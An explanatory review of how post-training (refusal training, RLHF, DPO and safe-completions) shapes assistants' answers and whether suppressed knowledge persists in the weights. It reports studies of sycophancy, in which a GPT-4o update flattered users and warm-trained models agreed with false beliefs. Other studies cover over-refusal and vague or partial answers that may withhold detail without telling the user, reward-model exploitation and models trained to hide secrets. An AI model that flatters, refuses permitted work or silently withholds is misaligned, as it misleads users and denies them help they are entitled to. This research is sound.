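# How refusal and preference training change what AI models say, and whether the suppressed content remains

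## How models are trained to refuse and to please

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to act as an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. This stage includes *refusal training*, which teaches the model to decline requests that its developer's policy disallows, and *preference training*, which moves it towards answers that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate more highly. Both clearly change what a model's answers contain, but it is harder to tell whether they also change what the model has stored.

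Suppose someone asks an AI model a harmless question, such as how much caffeine is too much in one day. A specific answer would be that about 400 milligrams, or roughly four cups of coffee, is a sensible ceiling for most healthy adults, and 200 milligrams in pregnancy. A *hedged* answer, worded to lower the stated confidence or force of its claims, might give the same figures but attribute them to "some sources" and add that tolerance varies and that a doctor can advise. A partial answer would explain that too much caffeine disturbs sleep and can make the heart race, and would recommend moderation without giving a number. A refusal would state that the assistant cannot give medical advice. Someone who sees only the partial answer or the refusal cannot tell whether the model still contains the number.

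### From base model to assistant

A base model does not reliably answer questions. Given the caffeine question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions about coffee, because the web has many lists of questions. The method for turning such models into assistants grew out of earlier work on summarising text and on continuing it in a given style. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a much broader range of requests and converted OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

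A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model also imitates any caution or padding in those answers.

The contractors then compared answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, explains that qualities such as tone, politeness and safety are hard to specify as a single correct response. It is easier to ask people which of two answers is better. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to fit a *reward model*, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. They fitted it so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often a rater would choose one over the other. On their scale, a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win about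 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

In the last step, *reinforcement learning*, the model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues note that the last two steps can be repeated, using new comparisons of the newest model's answers.

The reward model only roughly approximates human raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group about 70% of the time. They acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT over the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, but the paper lists "long hedging answers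 to simple questions" among the remaining faults.

A later paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), collects findings that reward models are biased towards length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. It also reports that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight bias towards longer answers in the preference data. But in *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it. Whether preference training makes answers longer therefore depends on the reward model.

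OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior. This was an early diagnosis, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, it does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

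Models need specific training data to learn when to refuse. InstructGPT is a poor example of refusal training because its developers told raters to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. A refusal dataset typically includes both disallowed requests and harmless ones that resemble them, so that the model learns to tell them apart rather than just react to alarming words. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, show one way to build such data at scale. They replace the harmful phrases in a disallowed request with blanks, then fill the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, so the two versions share nearly all their wording. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they still considered the softened request harmful. When people disagree this much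 about the boundary, the labels themselves are likely to cause some *false refusals* (declining a request that is harmless).

Current training follows the same outline, with more sources of reward. OpenAI describes training models to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then using reinforcement learning with signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Some developers also reward *safe completions*, which give what the policy allows and leave out the rest, instead of outright refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training towards a written constitution and the use of paid workers for "preference selection" and safety testing. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Such versions are useful for research because developers can compare them with similar but more cautious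 models.

### What the training does to an answer's probability

Reinforcement learning on the reward alone tends to go wrong. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which is normally the one that came out of the imitation step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in a standard form:

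maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over answers have moved from the old model's. The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes this change relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

This problem has an exact solution. For any question, the best possible new model gives each answer the probability

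new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Another recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the result as a tilt of the old model towards high-reward responses.

Suppose the old model answers the caffeine question specifically 50% of the time, hedges 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time (leaving out the partial answer to keep the sum short). Suppose also that the reward model, fitted to cautious raters, scores these answers 0, 1 and 2. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 0.5, 2.22 and 10.92, which total 13.64. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities in the fourth column below. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

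| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New, β = 0.5 | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 50% | 0 | 3.7% | 17.9% | 0.08% |
| Hedged | 30% | 1 | 16.3% | 29.2% | 2.7% |
| Refusal | 20% | 2 | 80.1% | 52.9% | 97.2% |

The answer that was most common is now the rarest, though nobody taught the model that it was false. At β = 0.5, someone who asked the question twenty times would still have a slightly better than even chance of seeing the specific answer at least once. At β = 0.25, it would appear about once in 1,200 attempts, which in ordinary use is hard to distinguish from never. Because the old probabilities are multiplied, an answer that had zero probability in the old model would stay at zero, however high its reward.

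The formula also underlies a shortcut that has become a common alternative to the full procedure. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around, so that the reward of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the question. When one compares two answers to the same question, that extra term cancels. A developer can then skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of answers, which is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For each pair, with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training minimises

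−log σ( β log[new(w) / old(w)] − β log[new(l) / old(l)] )

where σ is the function that converts a gap in reward into a probability of being chosen. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Refusal training fits this format easily: for a disallowed request, the refusal is w and the compliant answer is l.

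DPO has the same ideal solution as the penalised objective, but training can drift away from it. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability may then go to a third answer, particularly one that was already likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) traces the problem to the penalty built into standard DPO. With that penalty, and under mild conditions, all the answers in the training pairs are expected to lose probability. In the caffeine example, a developer who trained only on pairs preferring the hedged answer to the specific one could end up with a model that refuses more often, even though the training never rewarded a refusal.

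Reinforcement learning also departs from the ideal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reweighted old model as a target and training as a search for the model closest to it, which may not match it exactly. Some developers no longer aim at that target. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that improved performance with β set to zero, which removes the explicit pull towards the old model. The percentages in the table are best read as an illustration of the direction and rough strength of the pressure, not as a forecast for any actual assistant.

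These percentages also describe only the model's outputs, because the formula relates one set of answer probabilities to another and has no term for the model's internal workings. When the probability of a specific answer has dropped to 0.08%, the model may still represent the figure of 400 milligrams well, or it may have lost the figure and occasionally guess it by luck.

### Never learned, suppressed or erased

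Content that a model does not state may be in one of three conditions. It is *never learned* if the model did not acquire it, *suppressed* if the model still represents it but rarely or never states it, and *erased* if the model once represented it but no longer does and would have to relearn it from the start. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, points out that a model hiding an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output, so counting wrong answers or refusals cannot distinguish the two. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, similarly found in their experiments that a behaviour disappeared from the output long before the internal representations behind it decayed.

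If an earlier version of the same model, such as the base model, reliably gave the caffeine figure, "never learned" is ruled out. Without that check, it is easy to blame post-training for an ordinary failure of memory. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the surrounding passage, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning steps they failed to recall 25–33%. In a more extreme case from *Inside-Out* (2025), a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. These were plain factual questions that gave the models no evident reason to refuse,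 so a gap between what a model stores and what it states is not, by itself, evidence that refusal or preference training suppressed the answer.

To tell whether content is suppressed or erased, researchers try to bring it out without teaching it to the model again. This is called *elicitation*, a term for any method meant to bring out knowledge or abilities that a model has but does not show by default. Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none does. He also checks the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for signs that it can distinguish the right answer from decoys. One clean recovery shows that the content was there, but a failed attempt may only mean that the method was too weak. Dingeto accepts that light further training can restore some of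 the knowledge he counts as erased, so his category is looser than the strict definition above.

Further training offers a stricter test, because erased content should take as long to relearn as content the model never had. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a planted secret, which researchers had edited out of a model's answers, came back after a single training step on the secret itself. The paper concludes that "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". However, fast relearning alone does not show that the secret remained, since training on the secret also teaches it, and a short fact may be quick to learn from nothing. The relearning time has to be compared with that of a model that never had the secret. In the same paper's experiments, training on related text that never contained the secret did not undo the edit.

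*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes the ideal reference for that comparison as a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the topic. Because training such a model is expensive, the paper instead uses questions about invented entities that no model could have read about. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did train such models, after filtering one sensitive topic out of the training text. Their filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training on the topic as models whose safeguards came from post-training. This is roughly what one would expect if filtering keeps the content out of a model and post-training only holds it back, although the filters are imperfect and even these models may have seen traces of the topic.

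Some researchers study how training changes a model's answers. They compare answers before and after post-training, change the reward in controlled experiments, audit finished assistants on health and politics, or ask for the same content in another form. Others look for content that the answers leave out. They examine weights and activations, test politically censored models and models deliberately trained to keep a secret, train models further to see what content returns, and study models whose developers removed a topic or never taught it.

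## Tone, confidence and padding before and after training

Comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it is the most direct way to see how post-training changes answers. Researchers have also retrained assistants to change one feature of their style, and edited one feature of an answer to see how reward models' scores change. Because these studies change one thing at a time, or nearly so, they give better evidence about causes than an audit of a finished assistant.

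### Comparing the models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an assistant answer 1,000 varied requests, always choosing its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called the position *unshifted* if the token ranked first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower.

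Suppose the assistant answers the caffeine question with "Great question! For most healthy adults, the limit is about 400 milligrams a day." A base model could begin in many other ways, so it would probably rank "Great" low, and the word would count as shifted. After "the limit is about", the base model may well rank "400" first too, so that word would count as unshifted.

On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. Roughly 5–8% were shifted, depending on the pair of models. Only one of the three assistants had preference training, and the other two had only learned to imitate example answers, but similar words shifted in all three pairs. They included greetings and thanks, transitions such as "However" and "Instead", openings for lists, apologies, the "cannot" of a refusal, and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. Facts mostly fell at unshifted positions,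 such as the breed's name, weight and length in an answer about the Chihuahua. The two models also converged as the answer went on. After about the first five words, the assistant's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

The base model in this comparison always continues from the assistant's words, so the figures don't show what it would have written on its own. For instance, a base model given "I'm sorry, but I cannot" can predict much of what follows. A refusal could therefore be made up largely of unshifted words and still share no facts with a specific answer. The comparison also covers only the words the assistant wrote, so it can't show whether the model still represents what the assistant left out.

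Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *NUDGING* that a base model and its chat version differ most often where the base model gives no next word a high probability. On school mathematics problems, when the base model Llama-2-70b gave its top word a probability below 0.1, the chat version's top word was different more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of positions had a top-word probability below 0.5, but these accounted for over 80% of the positions where the two models' top words differed.

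The researchers then let a large base model write the answers and had a much smaller assistant supply words wherever the base model was this unsure. Llama-2-70b's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the 56.7% of its own chat version. The average for Gemma-2-27b, a Google model, rose from 12.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for its chat version. The small assistants paired with Llama and Gemma scored only 42.5% and 55.7% on their own, so they helped mainly by steering the larger models.

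The assistants also gave less specific answers on one of the benchmarks. In each puzzle, several people do or do not flip a coin, and the model has to say which way up the coin ends. The puzzle has a definite answer, but the large assistants tended to reply that the chance was 50%. The combined models scored 19 and 31 points higher than the two assistants.

### How superficial the training is

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which the LIMA paper had proposed earlier in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. LIMA supported this by showing that training on 1,000 carefully chosen example answers could produce a good assistant. Lin and colleagues used base models without any further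 training. They put three example answers in an assistant's style and some general instructions before each request, and found that strong base models could then match or surpass some trained assistants.

The hypothesis has held up better for style than for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Its own experiments support the same conclusion. A little imitation training taught a small model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the model's reasoning. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only strengthens existing ones. *EvoLM* (2025) reviews this dispute and cites work suggesting that reinforcement learning may not produce any fundamentally new patterns of reasoning.

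Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the word-by-word comparison between a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and much smaller models from the same family. Disagreement between an ordinary assistant and its base model fell as the answer grew and stayed low, but disagreement between the reasoning model and the ordinary models fell to about 20% of positions and then rose to around 30%. A small reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout, so size does not explain the gap. The disagreements clustered at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions because these disagreements, which also look like matters of style, kept recurring however much of the text the other model was given.

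Changing a small share of words can also matter a lot. *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), compared a base model with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at competition mathematics. The training rewarded correct answers, so it was not preference training, but the result affects how to read Lin's percentages. The probabilities for the next word barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in another. When the team used the second version's choices at fewer than 4% of positions in the base model's answers, accuracy on one contest rose from about 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Using the base model's choices at about 5% of positions in each of the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to about 8%. Many of the swapped words would have looked interchangeable to a human reader.

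Part of the disagreement comes from two undefined terms in the hypothesis, "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to get strong performance on a task. It finds that after post-training, far shorter programs achieve the same performance. On this account, post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach. The practical difference is still large, because someone who types a plain question supplies only a very short program.

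### Fewer doubts and more caveats

On factual questions, assistants sounded more sure of themselves than their base models, even though they had learned to write "However" and "Remember". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine 2023 assistants from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When the researchers simply asked the question, only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. With prompts that asked for reasoning or a stated level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Only 53% of the answers expressing certainty were correct.

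Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one with preference training. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the preference-trained model expressed certainty more often than doubt. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

They then tested a public reward model with questions about capital cities, varying only the wording of the response. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. If these scores follow the usual scale for reward models, the plain version would be expected to be preferred to the doubtful one more than 99% of the time.

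The reward model penalised doubt heavily, but the human raters whose choices it was trained on disfavoured doubt only slightly. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in the rejected texts, so the raters did not favour confident language in general. The comparison between the raters and the reward model is rough, because the rated texts were longer and more varied than the capital-city responses, and the doubtful ones may have been worse in other ways.

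Dropping expressions of doubt also affects whether people rely on an answer. In one experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain. When the wording expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look the answer up.

Post-training can remove expressions of doubt from an answer while adding safety caveats, so these results are compatible with Lin's list of shifted words, which includes such caveats. For example, "I think it's about 400 milligrams" expresses doubt about the figure, whereas "The limit is 400 milligrams. Remember to check with your doctor" states the figure as certain and adds a warning about relying on it. This shift can happen because raters disfavoured doubt about facts, while safety training encourages caution on sensitive topics.

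The methods also make the results look more opposed than they are. Lin and colleagues could count only words the assistant wrote. If the base model would have begun with "I think" and the assistant began with "The", their list would include "The" as a shifted word but would not show that "I think" was missing. Their requests were also broad and included safety-sensitive ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues used exam questions and questions about capitals. Neither team counted both caveats and doubts in the same set of answers before and after training, so this explanation is an inference from separate results. Audits of medical answers, covered later, count disclaimers directly.

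### Hedges and internal confidence

Even when an assistant hedges, the hedge may not reflect the model's internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. It estimated internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the original sentence. If an assistant wrote "I think the limit is 400 milligrams" and two of ten further answers contradicted it, its confidence in that sentence would be 0.8. Averaging these scores over every sentence that contains "I think" gives the confidence associated with that phrase for that model and set of questions.

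This test is lenient, because a model can use "perhaps" differently from people and pass if it does so consistently. The models still did poorly. Within one set of questions, a phrase's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.11 for GPT-5. GPT-5's error rose to 0.26 when the researchers applied the average to a different set. The phrases also had similar averages, even though the models' actual confidence varied widely.

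Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of this agreement arose because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether one of these models hedges than from which hedge it chooses.

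The models in these tests were instructed to hedge when uncertain, so the results do not show how often they would hedge unprompted. Liu and Cohan also did not test any base models and therefore cannot attribute the mismatch to preference training.

Further training can reduce it, though. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a number to each sentence and rewarded them when the number matched their internal confidence. Among the answers that did this well, the training gave extra weight to those where the model had also accurately judged its own success. This improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning and carried over to other tasks without a loss of accuracy. In a separate step, another language model added the hedges by rewriting each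 answer with phrases that fitted the numbers.

### Padding and vagueness

An answer can also become less specific without hedging, by getting longer or more general. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reward models encourage this. The researchers built pairs of answers to the same question that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

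They gave the pairs to four reward models and collected three human judgements per pair for 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, where the reward models chose the altered answer much more often than people did. In the caffeine example, an answer that mentions sleep, heart rate, mood and general health could score higher than one that gives the 400-milligram figure. Disagreement was only about 15% for structure, because people liked lists too.

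Reward models and people chose the flattering answer about equally often, but in different cases, so they disagreed on roughly 40% of the pairs. Overall rates don't show this disagreement, which is why the researchers also measured it on individual pairs. Three general-purpose assistants acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 examples from the human preference data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers had a list structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have strengthened these preferences. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the choice made was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people judging the same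 test pairs. Training data is most convincing as an explanation for the structure and jargon biases, because raters' choices in that data leaned the same way as the reward models.

The researchers then changed the data. They added pairs in which the better answer beat a version of the worse one that they had rewritten to exaggerate the feature, and trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but unevenly:

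| Feature | What the altered answer has more of | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Broad claims in place of specific ones | −22.8 |
| Jargon | Unneeded technical terms | −17.1 |
| Length | Words that add little information | −3.4 |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user and praise | +3.8 |
| Structure | Lists in place of prose | +4.7 |

The two increases came from overcorrection, because the original reward models had not favoured flattery or lists more than people did. The experiment shows that the choice of training pairs can strengthen or weaken a bias towards vague answers. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an assistant on the reward models' scores, so they did not measure how much vaguer its answers would become.

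### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied tone by training assistants to sound warmer, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They trained five assistants, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked each original assistant and its warm version the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

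The warm versions made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.43 after the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user showed deference to the assistant. When the user stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the belief.

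Some of the warm answers were evasive. For example, when asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026, in a summary under the same title).

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the assistants on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the cold versions made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm replies were shorter than the originals (734 characters against 877), but the average effect fell only to 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Instructing an assistant to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The warm and original versions also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so weaker safeguards do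 not explain the errors.

The training used only imitation, with no reward model or human ratings. Changing the tone of the example answers was therefore enough to reduce accuracy, even though the instructions for rewriting them were to keep the facts the same. The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that a model trained on warm language may also learn to avoid contradicting people.

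The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the errors. But these tests used different questions, so they cannot show that a warm model still contained the particular facts it got wrong.

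## Experiments on partial answers and refusals

Safety training affects how much of an answer the user gets, as well as how the answer sounds. For years, developers usually trained models to either comply in full or decline, based on the request. Since 2025, OpenAI has also trained its models to decide how much detail to give.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two requests for the same technical information about fireworks. The first read like an engineering exercise, and the second sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered the first in full and gave the second a one-line refusal. The information was equally risky both times, so at least one response was a mistake.

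OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing along with the training. Under the old policy, a model refused any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may answer a question about how car thieves work, for example, but only by giving a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter public summary of the work, describes this as a shift from judging the user's input to judging the model's output.

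### Three response modes and one reward

The training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples written in one of three modes:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without working details, when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, when the model can't safely meet even part of the request

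To make these examples, the researchers gave a reasoning model the request with the relevant policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. They then removed the policy from the request, so the model in training learned to reason about rules that were not in its prompt.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores how safe the response is (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

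r = h × s

A response that severely violates the policy has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate scores. A response can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a clear and well-reasoned refusal.

The table below applies the formula to the question about car thieves and the earlier question about caffeine. The scores are invented, and each type of response has the same helpfulness score for both questions to keep the comparison simple.

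| Response | h | s, car theft | r, car theft | s, caffeine | r, caffeine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

On car theft, the reward for the partial answer is three times that for the full answer and six times that for the bare refusal. Training therefore pushes the model to answer but leave out detail. Under the reweighting formula from the first section, with β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 would multiply the odds of the partial answer over the full one by about 55.

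The full answer to the caffeine question earns the higher reward because it is judged safe. But suppose the safety model wrongly scores it 0.5, perhaps because the question mentions a dangerous dose. Its reward then drops to 0.5, below the partial answer's. With these numbers, the full answer earns more only if its safety score is above 0.6, which is the partial answer's helpfulness divided by the full answer's. As the model gets better at writing partial answers, less doubt about safety is needed for them to earn more than full answers. Training can therefore make harmless answers vaguer, although the formula alone can't show how often this happens.

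Both reward models score only the final response, so the reward does not depend on what the model knows or works out beforehand. In the fireworks example, GPT-5's written reasoning listed the kinds of figures it should withhold from its reply. This looks like suppression, but GPT-5 could have listed those kinds of figures without knowing the figures themselves.

### What the new training changed

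Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training method. The second pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so only the controlled pair can isolate the effect of the method.

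The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four answers to each prompt from every model. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (requests with unclear intent that could serve good or bad ends) and malicious. It also judged whether each answer was safe and graded its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

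| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Improved | Small gain | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of over 1 point | Safer by 10 percentage points, much more helpful |

Helpfulness scores rose most on malicious prompts, but the model may not have supplied more of what the user wanted. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and either a partial answer or a good alternative scores 3, so a model can gain two points by offering a good alternative instead of a bare refusal.

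The averages also leave out every unsafe answer, so two models' averages can cover different sets of answers, and comparing them can mislead in either direction. Suppose one model answers ten dual-use requests in full. Two of the answers are unsafe and the other eight each score 4, so its average is 4. A second model gives the same eight answers but replaces the two unsafe ones with partial answers that score 3. Its average is 3.8, although it has served users better.

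OpenAI was also grading its own models against its own policy. As a check, it had outside reviewers compare models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison, without a policy to consult. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. However, the reviewers saw both answers side by side, so they could notice omissions that an ordinary user, who sees only one answer, might miss.

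The safe-completion models' mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

None of these measures records whether the model told the user that it had left something out. GPT-5 did so in its reply about fireworks, which opened by naming the details it would not give. But the safe-completion mode, as Yuan and colleagues define it, requires only general guidance within the limits of the policy, so a user may get an overview with no sign that anything was withheld.

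### Partial answers in other models

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models from several developers on the same product of safety and helpfulness. Each of its 115 sets of prompts has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, so that only the apparent intent changes. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56 out of 1, and the average across models was 0.42.

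When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use versions safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower on average. The helpfulness scale has four grades, a third of a point apart, so this gap is equivalent to about one answer in eight dropping by one grade. Either the models withheld little in these safe answers or the scale was too coarse to show it. The scores also depend on a single grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the models tested.

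Making an answer more general can deprive the user of detail without making it much safer. Uppaal and colleagues distinguished high-level answers to the original question from concrete answers to a safer version of it. The high-level answers were often still unsafe, because an overview can reveal a weak point or a strategy without giving any steps. The concrete answers were unsafe much less often.

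Studies that count only refusals treat partial answers the same as full ones. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with biological research, making each request five times. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nine of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, partial help with the most sensitive requests.

A refusal may also come from outside the model. In the same study, 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models fell under one reason code, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects a few standard templates and how they accessed the models, more than case-by-case reasoning. If a separate filter blocks a request, the refusal is not evidence of how post-training changed the model itself.

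### Kinds of refusal

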